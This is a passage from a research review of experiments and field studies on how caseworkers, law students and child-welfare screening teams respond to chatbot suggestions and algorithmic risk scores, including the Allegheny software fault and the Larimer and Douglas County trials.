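**break-even accuracy = (unaided − with wrong suggestion) ÷ (with correct suggestion − with wrong suggestion)**

On easy questions, this is (75.0 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%. The table shows the same calculation for each level of difficulty, based on Gosciak and colleagues' results.

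| Difficulty | Questions | Unaided | With correct suggestion | With wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

On easy questions, a correct chatbot suggestion raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45, so the chatbot improves overall accuracy only if it is right more than four times for every time it is wrong. On hard questions, the proportions are reversed.

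The 81% figure comes from only four questions and is probably too high because of how the researchers labelled them. They classed each question as easy or hard after the test, based on how well the unaided caseworkers had done on it. Those 31 people took four different versions of the test, so a question that appeared in only one version had roughly eight unaided answers. Some questions will have ended up in the easy group because those few people happened to do well, which exaggerates both the unaided score and the fall from it. The opposite error affects the hard group and may help explain why its break-even point is below what random guessing would achieve.

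Three other results avoid this problem because they come from three questions that Gosciak and colleagues chose in advance to appear in every version of the test. On these questions combined, caseworkers got 58% right unaided, 82% with correct suggestions and 25% with wrong ones. The break-even point for these questions is 59%. Wrong suggestions still lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, so they do harm even if 81% is too high as a general threshold for easy questions.

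Real chatbots are close enough to these thresholds that a modest difference in accuracy could determine whether they help caseworkers. Gosciak and colleagues also tested a chatbot that Nava, a public benefit corporation, had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers rewrote them as open questions. Caseworkers' scores on easy questions would rise from 75% to 77% if the chatbot's accuracy on those questions were 85%, but would fall to 72% if it were 76%. A chatbot may well do better on easy questions than on average, but an agency would need to test that before showing suggestions to staff who already know the answers.

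It also matters who decides when a suggestion appears. In the experiment, every question came with a suggestion. In an office, a caseworker will usually turn to a chatbot when they don't know the answer, which is when it helps most. Software that attaches a recommendation to every case loses this advantage.

### Correct suggestions that caseworkers ignored

The caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy until it reached about 80%, then lagged behind. With chatbots that were at least 96% accurate, caseworkers scored 76%, about 20 percentage points less than they would have scored by copying every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a much larger problem than caseworkers following wrong suggestions.

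With a chatbot that is right 85% of the time on the 35 questions discussed above, caseworkers would lose more points by not accepting correct suggestions than by being misled by wrong ones. Their average score would be about 23 points higher if they accepted every correct suggestion, and about 3 points higher if wrong suggestions did no harm.

A caseworker who gives up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion leaves the client worse off because of the chatbot, whereas one who ignores a correct suggestion gives the client the answer they would probably have got before the chatbot arrived. An agency could reasonably give more weight to the first kind of mistake, but it would have to count each one as about eight ignored correct suggestions before the first kind became the larger loss overall.

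The caseworkers could hardly tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, so encouraging them to accept more suggestions would lead them to accept more of both. If they copied every answer from an 85% accurate chatbot, they would score 85%, compared with the 73% they actually scored with chatbots of roughly that accuracy. Their clients would get better answers on average, but the caseworkers would no longer catch any of the chatbot's errors.

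### A real chatbot in daily use

Caseworkers outside the experiment could also choose not to open the chatbot. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Amplifi, a nonprofit that provides software for caseworkers, had added it to a web tool for helping clients find benefits and tax credits. The chatbot drew its answers from approved documents and linked to them.

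About 65% of the caseworkers used the chatbot, and they entered an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined during the pilot. A few people used it heavily, mostly at sites where staff had taken an active part in the training and where managers and colleagues encouraged them. The researchers also examined whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome, but the results were inconclusive because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey.

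Organisations that take in new clients quickly used the chatbot more than those that work with the same clients for a long time. This may be because workers in a hurry are more willing to ask a machine. However, workers who meet many new clients also face more questions about eligibility, so they would have more reason to use the chatbot even without time pressure.

Chen and colleagues estimate from the randomised experiment that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40%. The pilot did not measure how often caseworkers passed on wrong answers, but it suggests that some would rarely see one. A caseworker who asks one question a week of a chatbot that is right 85% of the time will get a wrong answer about every seven weeks. A chatbot that goes unused can't cause automation bias or help with the hard questions.

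### Reviewers who could check the file

The caseworkers in the experiment had to rely on memory because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice on people who had the evidence in front of them. A default judgment is a court ruling in favour of a creditor because the person they sued did not respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. Court attorneys spend an average of about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

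Sixty-six law students stood in for the court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The case files averaged about 55 pages. Some students worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that judged whether the case met each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. These students could open the original page to check a quotation.

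Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 26% less time. The gains were largest when the reviewer had to search a long file for one fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the debtor's last payment, which determines whether the creditor sued too late, rose from 78% to 88%.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On the items where its recommendations were wrong, Worledge and colleagues found that unaided students generally got a few more right, so there was some overreliance. This loss in accuracy was much smaller than the gain from correct recommendations.

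By the break-even calculation, this task should have been risky. Unaided students were already right 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the requirement, so wrong advice could have spoiled many correct answers. It probably spoiled few because the students could easily check the recommendation against a quoted passage and then against the page it came from. In the simple model of checking, this reduces the effort a check takes and raises the chance that the check will find an error.

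The two experiments differ in other ways that could also explain the result. Gosciak and colleagues deliberately picked the most plausible wrong answers, while the court assistant's errors were not selected. The students had just been trained on the exact requirements they were checking. Every student who saw a recommendation also saw quotations, so the experiment cannot show how much the quotations helped. The assistant made few errors and the files contained few serious defects, so the most important comparison rests on a small number of cases.

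Court staff might do worse than the students, because a reviewer with four minutes may accept a recommendation without opening the page. They might also gain more from the assistant, because they are currently less accurate. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff keep checking once they are used to the assistant.

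### From invented tasks to real cases

These experiments can establish cause and effect, which office records rarely can. Gosciak and colleagues' results are strong evidence that wrong advice can lead experienced caseworkers to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. The Dutch experiments show just as clearly that people do not automatically prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. The two findings are compatible, because Gosciak and colleagues did not test whether the same wrong advice from a coworker would have caused as many errors.

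The size of an effect is much harder to generalize from an experiment to an office. Wrong chatbot suggestions lowered accuracy on easy questions by almost two-thirds, but the effect on the answers clients receive would depend on how often staff consult the chatbot, how often it is wrong and how hard the questions are. The caseworkers estimated that only about half of the test questions resembled their daily work.

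At work, caseworkers can also check the suggestions they receive. Almost half of the participants said they used Google more than once a day at work, and many regularly asked colleagues. The experiment did not allow this, which may have made wrong suggestions more harmful than they would be in an office. It also meant that the experiment could not observe the central behaviour in automation bias, which is failing to check when one could.

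No family lost food assistance because of a decision in these experiments, and no police officer had to explain to a supervisor why they had ignored the system. Fear of blame can make workers more or less likely to follow a recommendation, so its absence does not bias the results in a predictable direction. Each experiment also covered only a short period, so the effect of long-term use is uncertain. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that are usually right.

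None of the experiments varied the number of cases waiting, so they provide no direct evidence that heavy caseloads cause deference. The closest evidence concerns tiredness. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, the accuracy of unaided caseworkers fell by about 0.3 percentage points with each question, or roughly 13 points over the whole test, while the accuracy of those given chatbot suggestions rose slightly. The aided caseworkers did not agree with the chatbot significantly more often towards the end, so there is no sign that they became more deferential as they tired. However, the test took most people about half an hour, which is less tiring than a full day of seeing clients.

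These experiments resemble benefits advice more than child protection. A question about medical expenses has an answer in the rules, and a multiple-choice test can reproduce most of what a caseworker needs to know. A child protection hotline worker has heard the caller's voice, can ask another question and may remember the family from an earlier report. The worker therefore has more reasons to disagree with a score than a participant who sees only a table listing three teachers.

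## Decision records from the Allegheny child-abuse hotline

Hotline workers in Allegheny County have used a risk score in decisions about families since August 2016. For part of that time, a software fault displayed wrong scores. Researchers have used the county's records to see whether the workers' decisions followed the wrong scores.

### What the tool predicts and what workers see

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse, but hotline staff can decide whether to investigate reports of neglect and other risks to a child. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores these discretionary reports.

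The first version of the screening tool, which the county used until late 2018, contained two models. One estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the report in. The second version predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

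The tool uses county records about the children and adults in the report, including their earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history and use of public mental health services. The first version also used public assistance records. The second version dropped those and added birth records.

The software turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees a single number, which in the first version was the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If one child scored 15 on the foster-care model and a brother scored 10 on the new-report model, the worker saw 15. The screen showed no reasons for the score.

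Workers take the call, look up the family's records and enter the details before running the tool. The whole job takes 25 to 35 minutes on average (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). Workers therefore know a good deal about the family before they see the score, which should make them less likely to defer to it. A supervisor then reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

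In the years the studies cover, a report with a foster-care score of 18 or more received a "mandatory screen-in" flag. A supervisor could still screen the report out, but had to document the reasons. The second version added a similar label for low-risk reports, which were screened out by default.

The county still appears to use the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the model in the present tense as supporting call screeners and supervisors. The Allegheny studies below use records from 2015 to 2019, so staff may now use the tool differently.

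### A fault that worked as an experiment

A software fault sometimes caused the Allegheny child-abuse hotline to display false scores, which would have been unethical to do deliberately as an experiment. When the software looked up a family's history, it sometimes returned zero although the database held a higher number. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compares the displayed scores with later recalculations of what should have appeared.

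Suppose two reports both show a score of 12. For one, 12 is correct, but for the other, the software missed several earlier reports about the family and the correct score is 17. Workers who followed only the score would screen in both kinds of report at the same rate. If workers screen in the second kind more often, they must be using other information. Researchers can use scores that are too low to test for omission errors and scores that are too high to test for commission errors.

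A longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The displayed score was too low for 53% of them, too high for 24% and exactly right for 22%. Most of the errors were small, and some occurred because the records changed after the call.

Workers paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the flag, compared with 71% afterwards. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for. The tool therefore seems to have changed which families the county investigated.

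But workers did not rely on the score alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher than the one shown, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators' later decisions supported this choice. Of the reports screened in from this range, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

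When a report should have carried the flag, workers screened it in at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. This is the best evidence against omission errors.

Workers showed less sign of correcting for scores that were too high. They treated these scores much like correct ones, except at the top of the scale. They screened in 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those that should not have had a flag. That is still above the overall screen-in rate of about 45%, so the flag may have led to some unnecessary investigations, although many of the wrongly flagged reports probably had fairly high correct scores too.

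### Did workers notice the errors?

The results are strong evidence that workers used other information, but they don't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. The fault affected what the software retrieved, but workers could still find the correct records in the county's data system. A worker who read the file and formed a view would often have reached the right decision without suspecting the score was wrong.

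This made the errors unusually easy to overcome. If a model is wrong because the file is wrong, reading the file will not reveal the error. Many of the workers had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff might not do as well.

The fault was not random either, because the features of a case partly predicted the size of the error. Among reports with the same correct score, those with underestimated scores led to services more often than those with no error, which suggests that they were riskier in ways the model did not capture. Staff may therefore have screened in some of the extra reports because the call was more worrying, rather than to correct the score.

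In the longer study, 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the flag appeared without it. Workers screened in flagged and unflagged reports from this group at about the same rate, yet the group's overall rate had risen after the tool was introduced. The study gives two possible reasons. Most of the unflagged reports still showed fairly high scores, and the tool may have made workers pay more attention to families' past records in general. If the second reason is right, the tool influenced workers even when they disregarded a particular score, and a comparison of right and wrong scores would not detect that influence.

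### When screening out needed a supervisor

The longer study did report a slight tendency towards automation bias where a supervisor had to approve a screen-out. In a regression that controlled for the type of allegation, the worker and the month, a mistaken flag multiplied the odds of a screen-in by about 2.4. Reports with a mistaken flag were also less likely to lead to services, which suggests that some of the extra investigations were unnecessary.

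The evidence is weak because only 41 reports had a mistaken flag. The effect on screening had a p-value of 0.02, above the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01.

Fear of blame could also explain the result, since overriding a flag required a supervisor's approval and written reasons. The mistaken score and these requirements always occurred together, so it is impossible to distinguish fear of blame from automation bias using the records.

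### What the tool would have done alone

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those of a hypothetical hotline that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table uses the revised figures.

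| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The tool alone would have screened in 68% of Black children and 50% of white children, while workers using it screened in 50% and 43%. Workers clearly did not reproduce the tool's racial gap. But the gap in their own decisions was almost as small before they had the tool, so the figures are poor evidence that workers decided more fairly with it than without it.

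The tool-alone figures also use the corrected scores, which workers often did not see. Part of the disagreement could therefore come from the fault, especially since Cheng and Chouldechova found that it affected Black and white children differently. The longer study of the fault avoids this problem by using the scores shown to workers. Screening in the reports with the highest scores at the workers' overall rate would have selected 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points. Workers selected 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points, so the fault does not fully explain the difference between the tool and the workers.

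The choice of 15 as the cut-off doesn't seem to explain why the workers' gap was smaller, because in the original analysis it was smaller at every cut-off from 10 to 20. The choice could matter because the imaginary hotline investigates more families overall. In the revised data, it would screen in about 59% of these Black and white children, compared with 47% for the workers.

### Were the overrides good decisions?

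Overriding the higher scores for Black children would narrow the racial gap whether or not the overrides were right. The overrides would have spared families needless investigations if the scores mainly reflected more frequent contact with public agencies, but some would have left children unprotected if the scores reflected greater danger.

Cheng and colleagues therefore tried to measure accuracy. They counted a screen-in as correct if the child was later removed from home within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months. A screen-out was correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%.

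The revised data reversed the result, with accuracy of 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. The main changes were in how the county identified individual children and excluded families with active cases. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Because the ranking depends on how researchers clean the data, it is not a sound basis for praising or criticising the workers' overrides.

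A deeper problem with the measure is that the county's decision affects the outcome. Screening out a report makes removal less likely and may make a new report more likely.

An override can also be sensible when the score is right. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report about a child who was already in custody after a juvenile court case. The family had a long history with public services, and the tool gave a score of 20. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because an investigation would serve no purpose. The score may have been a fair estimate of long-term risk, but the caseworker had to decide whether this report needed an investigation. Interviews with Allegheny staff suggest that workers were often deciding something different from what the score estimated.

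### Experienced and newer workers

Workers hired after the launch should be more likely to follow a wrong score if the ability to resist one comes from having done the job without scores. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior workers, who had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch, with 16 junior workers, who started after it, and 49 temporary staff.

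Junior workers' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers' did. Among otherwise similar reports, each additional point in the displayed score was associated with an increase of 1.1 percentage points in the chance that a junior worker screened in the report, compared with 0.8 for a senior worker. Between scores of 1 and 20, the difference is about 21 percentage points for junior workers and 15 for senior workers.

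However, the junior workers were no worse at dealing with wrong scores. In all three groups, workers screened in unflagged reports about 14 or 15 percentage points more often when the score was an underestimate than when a score of the same size was correct. Temporary staff also followed the score no more closely than senior staff, which counts against a simple link between inexperience and deference.

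Junior workers may have agreed more closely with the score because they relied on it more, or because their own judgement happened to resemble the model's. Their closer agreement may not have been a fault, since senior workers could have been ignoring useful information. Senior workers also screened in more reports at every score, perhaps because supervisors gave them the more complex cases. Supervisors made the final decisions for all three groups, so their judgement may have hidden some of the differences between workers.

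### A county where only morning teams saw the score

The Allegheny records contain no comparison group of workers who lacked the score during the same months. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found a closer match in a large county in the western United States, where screening teams could see a risk score in the morning but not in the afternoon because of a software limitation.

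The teams consist of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who discuss up to four reports an hour. The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal within two years. By design, the model uses past records and ignores the new allegation. The county introduced the model in December 2021 and told teams to treat the score as an extra piece of information. The study covers about 130,000 records of children in reports from October 2020 to September 2023.

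Haim and Vaithianathan found that access to the score had only small effects, and its overall effect on screening in was mostly not statistically significant. According to the abstract, access reduced screen-ins for low-risk reports and led teams to choose the less intrusive of two responses more often. But one passage in the results describes an increase in screen-ins for low-risk reports, so the direction of this effect is uncertain. The effects did not extend to higher-risk reports, and they faded over time.

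The theory of complacency predicts the opposite of this fading. The teams may have kept to their own judgement or stopped looking at the score, neither of which would be automation bias.

The comparison between morning and afternoon teams is weaker than it sounds because they received somewhat different kinds of report. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%. The researchers had no reliable record of which earlier reports went to morning teams, so they could not check whether the gap existed before the launch. Random assignment would have avoided this problem, as in *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool. Vaithianathan helped build the Allegheny model, so she is not fully independent in the debate about these tools.

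The study also had no set of scores known to be wrong, so it can show how much the scores influenced teams but not whether teams followed wrong ones.

### What the records leave out

None of these studies compared busy days with quiet ones. Allegheny's workers often had half an hour for a report, and the western county's teams had about 15 minutes. Workers who override wrong scores under those conditions might not if they had a long queue and two minutes per call.

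The records also do not show which decisions were right. In the study of the fault, a "correct" score is the one the model would have given with the right data. Workers who departed from a wrong score usually moved closer to the correct one, but that score could itself be wrong about the child. The researchers also had no unaided comparison group for the wrong scores, because they could not reproduce the fault to work out which reports from before the launch would have received them.

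Other measures of success have similar gaps. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, an evaluation for the county, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The screen-out measure can miss children who were in danger during those months but were not reported. By these measures, accuracy rose for screen-ins and may have fallen slightly for screen-outs.

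Workers also had information that the model and the researchers lacked, such as a caller's tone or a detail in the allegation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a blog post by one of the researchers, describes a worker reading a report about a couple with a one-year-old. A relative had described a filthy house and cocaine use. A visit showed that the house was clean and the mother had been sober for a year, but the father said he had recently started using drugs again. The worker then ran the tool, saw a high score and decided to investigate, which could have been because of either the score or what the father said.

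## Field trials and recorded meetings in child protection

Researchers in Colorado have tried to separate the influence of a risk score from that of everything else a team knows. They randomly varied which teams or families had a score and recorded teams discussing reports.

### A trial in which some families had no score

In *Better Together*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies as Larimer County. Three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. The teams screened in about 30% of reports, compared with about 50% nationally.

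The county's tool estimated a child's risk of being removed from home within two years, on the same 1-to-20 scale as Allegheny's tool. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and left out the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything it used.

From November 2020 to March 2022, teams looked up each report in the tool, which showed scores for a randomly chosen group of households and none for the rest. A household stayed in the same group if it was reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

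### Fewer injuries from the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills judged the results by statewide hospital records. These are a better test than the number of removals, because child-protection officials decide which children are removed but not which are admitted to hospital. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The p-value was 0.068, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

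The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect into a "harm index". Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children. The share of children with extremely high values fell from 1.5% to 0.6%.

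The evidence for a benefit is fairly good but not conclusive. All six kinds of visit became less common. Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes in advance, but they did not register a way to combine them or the test of extreme values. When they counted separate visits, the number fell by 13% (p = 0.100). The trial is also part of a research programme led by two developers of such tools, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein.

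### Race and disadvantage

Where teams had no scores, harm was significantly higher among girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families than among other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller where teams had scores, but the reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error and corrected.

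The teams' decisions differed most for Black children with below-average risk scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in these children than other children with similar scores. With the tool, they were about equally likely to screen in either group. A low score may have led workers to question an assumption about the family rather than to confirm a stereotype.

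But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison contained as few as 23. The researchers found no sign that more low-scoring Black children came to harm as a result, although they had too few cases to detect a moderate increase.

### Better decisions that did not track the score

Teams that could see the tool's scores did not screen in more of the children with high scores, as they would have if they had deferred to it. A child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a low score, whether or not the team could see the score. The overall rate of investigation did not change either.

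The law partly explains this. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history, while a long history does not justify one if the new allegation falls short of abuse or neglect. Investigators had also visited 30% of the children with the highest scores within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

The teams nevertheless seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. Among children they screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score (significant only at the 10% level). Random assignment had made the two groups of families similar at the start, so the teams most likely left fewer children in danger. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children screened in when the teams had the tool, compared with 6% when they did not.

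Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' discussion notes. When a score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The researchers suggest that because the score summarised the family's history, workers could focus more on what had changed. This is plausible, but word counts are weak evidence of how workers reasoned, and a general reminder to consider the family's history might have had some of the same effect.

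Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports. It was concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital. If the score helps by improving discussion, an office that has only two minutes for each report may benefit much less.

The trial cannot show what happens when a score is wrong, because the researchers did not plant errors or compare the scores with verified answers. It is good evidence that these teams did not defer mechanically to the scores, but it does not rule out commission errors in individual cases.

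### Whether the algorithm could have done better alone

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions. State law prohibited testing this on real families, so they used the children whose teams had no score. They ranked these children by risk and assumed that the algorithm would screen in the top 30%, the same share as the teams. They then had four groups, based on whether the team, the algorithm, both or neither would screen the child in.

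| Workers without the tool | Algorithm alone | Harm assumed under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | Screens in | As observed |
| Screened out | Screens out | As observed |
| Screened in | Screens out | As observed, even though the child would have lost the investigation |
| Screened out | Screens in | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit from investigation |

For a child in the last group, the calculation is:

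**harm under the algorithm = max(y − R, H)**

Here y is the child's actual harm index, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. If y is 0.5 and R is 0.3, the estimate is 0.2. The researchers tried many values of R because nobody knows the true value.

The third row deliberately favours the algorithm by assuming that no child suffers from losing an investigation. Even so, workers who had the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone for any value of R below 1 standard deviation, though the difference was not statistically significant. The claim in the abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore more definite than this comparison allows. However, the assumption does make it more likely that the true difference favours the workers.

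The calculation may instead understate what the algorithm could have achieved, because it subtracts the same R from every child in the last row. A few children had an index many standard deviations above average, and an investigation might have prevented most of the harm to them.

A separate comparison tests whether the teams should have followed high scores more often. Among children with the highest score, 20, whom teams screened out, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the overall mean when teams did not have the tool and 0.1 above it when they did (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams with the tool still screened out some children with the highest score, but these children were apparently in less danger. A rule requiring an investigation at that score would therefore have prevented little further harm.

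The algorithm alone would also have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than unaided workers did. This estimate needs fewer assumptions because it depends only on which children the algorithm would have selected.

### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, began using a similar tool in February 2019. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes daily meetings of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, who had to agree on each decision. For the trial, the county randomly chose which teams could see the score.

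Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in 2025. According to a summary by Eiermann and colleagues, teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites an estimate from an earlier version of the trial paper that the tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5%, or just over half a minute for a 12-minute discussion.

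### What teams said when the score appeared

The county also filmed 52 team meetings, and Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman analysed transcripts of the 41 with usable recordings. These meetings covered 207 reports, some of which teams discussed without access to the score. Teams spent one to 40 minutes on a report. On average, they spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and nearly three on their first discussion. Teams with the tool then looked at the score and made a final decision.

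Teams moved on when the score matched their view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. One caseworker said that a low score after a decision to screen out "makes sense", and another said that if the score supported a decision, "you're good".

Scores near the middle of the 1-to-20 scale frustrated the teams. One caseworker described a 12 as "a very neutral number for me", and another considered such scores "useless". The problem was partly how they read the scale. A middling score did not mean an even chance of removal from home, because the share of children removed was below 5% for every score under 9 and only 35% for a score of 20. The screen displayed these percentages, which might have been more informative, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

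Teams looked for faults in the tool when its score contradicted their judgment. Sometimes they guessed the score before revealing it, and they expected a long family history to produce a high one. In one case, a team screened out a neglect report that the tool had scored at 19. A caseworker argued that the tool had not accounted for details of the parents' behavior, since the child had soap, though only in small pieces, and had eventually got home from school.

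Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The model did not use the new allegation, so it could not account for a recent injury or a parent's decision to stop medication. Others were guesses. Caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this model did not use criminal records. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. A score of 16 led a team to look again at a report of physical abuse in which somebody could not rule out a suspicious cause for a child's cuts. After a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse, a team contacted the colleagues already handling another report about the child and proposed a joint investigation. In both cases, workers responded to the score by reviewing the evidence or consulting people who knew more, rather than simply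 obeying it.

Both changes were also towards investigation, as would be expected if staff feared blame. The county had planned for managers to review high-scoring reports that a team wanted to screen out, which may have added to the pressure to investigate.

A regression found no significant association between scores and decisions (coefficient −0.02 on the log-odds scale, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). This fits the conversations, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the odds of a screen-in were about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The transcripts are better evidence than the regression that teams rarely changed their minds.

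Being filmed may have affected the discussions. One caseworker told a colleague that the research was "why they're watching us", and a team under observation might take more care to show independent judgement. Eiermann and colleagues think the workers did not censor themselves much, because the workers chatted freely about their personal interests. The recordings also come from a single county, soon after it introduced the tool. The county has since updated the tool, and longer use could have made teams either more deferential or more dismissive.

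### Why accepting only agreeable scores is a failure of checking

A team that uses a score as a check should be willing to learn from it whether it supports or contradicts the team's decision. The Douglas County teams objected that the model ignored the new allegation, but they raised this only when the score conflicted with their decision. The same omission makes a low score less reassuring when it agrees with the team's decision.

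Suppose a team is 80% sure that it should screen out a report. It expects a low score three times out of four. A low score should raise its confidence to 90%, and a high score should reduce it to 50%. Averaged over both possibilities, its confidence should stay the same:

**0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%**

If the team accepts low scores but explains away high ones, the average becomes:

**0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 80% = 87.5%**

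The team has become more confident without changing any decisions, so it is still right only 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them.

Agreement between the team and the model can also be less informative than it looks, because both use many of the same records. If a family has just moved from another state, both may see little history and underestimate the risk. The low score then appears to confirm the team's judgement, even though it is based on the same incomplete history.

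This is closer to selective adherence, which experiments with police officers have also found, than to classic automation bias. The team has examined the report and reached its own decision before seeing the score, so any error begins with the team. The score could still do some harm by discouraging second thoughts, particularly when an unsure team would otherwise have made another phone call.

The teams may have had good reason to reject the conflicting scores, since they had information that the model lacked, such as whether another social worker was already visiting the family. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so the study cannot show whether the overrides were right.

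### Why the two trials seem to disagree

| | Larimer County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| When teams saw the score | After hearing the report, before deliberating | After discussing it and reaching a first decision |
| What researchers randomised | Households | Teams on particular days |
| Reports normally screened in | About 30% | About 60% to 70% before the tool |
| Effect on screening decisions | No change in the overall rate or in how closely decisions followed the score | Slightly more high-risk reports screened in |
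| Effect on child injuries | 21% fewer hospital admissions (p = 0.068) | Too little statistical power to tell |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers could measure. Larimer County's teams did not follow the scores closely either, and a study of their investigation rate alone would have found almost no effect, but hospital records showed a benefit. According to Grimon and Mills, the Douglas County trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on such outcomes, partly because of disruption from COVID-19. Its small effect on decisions therefore does not show whether children benefited.

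The method of randomisation also made an effect harder to find in Douglas County. A team with different access to the score might handle a new report about the same family, so many families in the comparison group could eventually have had a score. This would reduce the difference between the groups. In Larimer County, households stayed in their original group for the whole trial.

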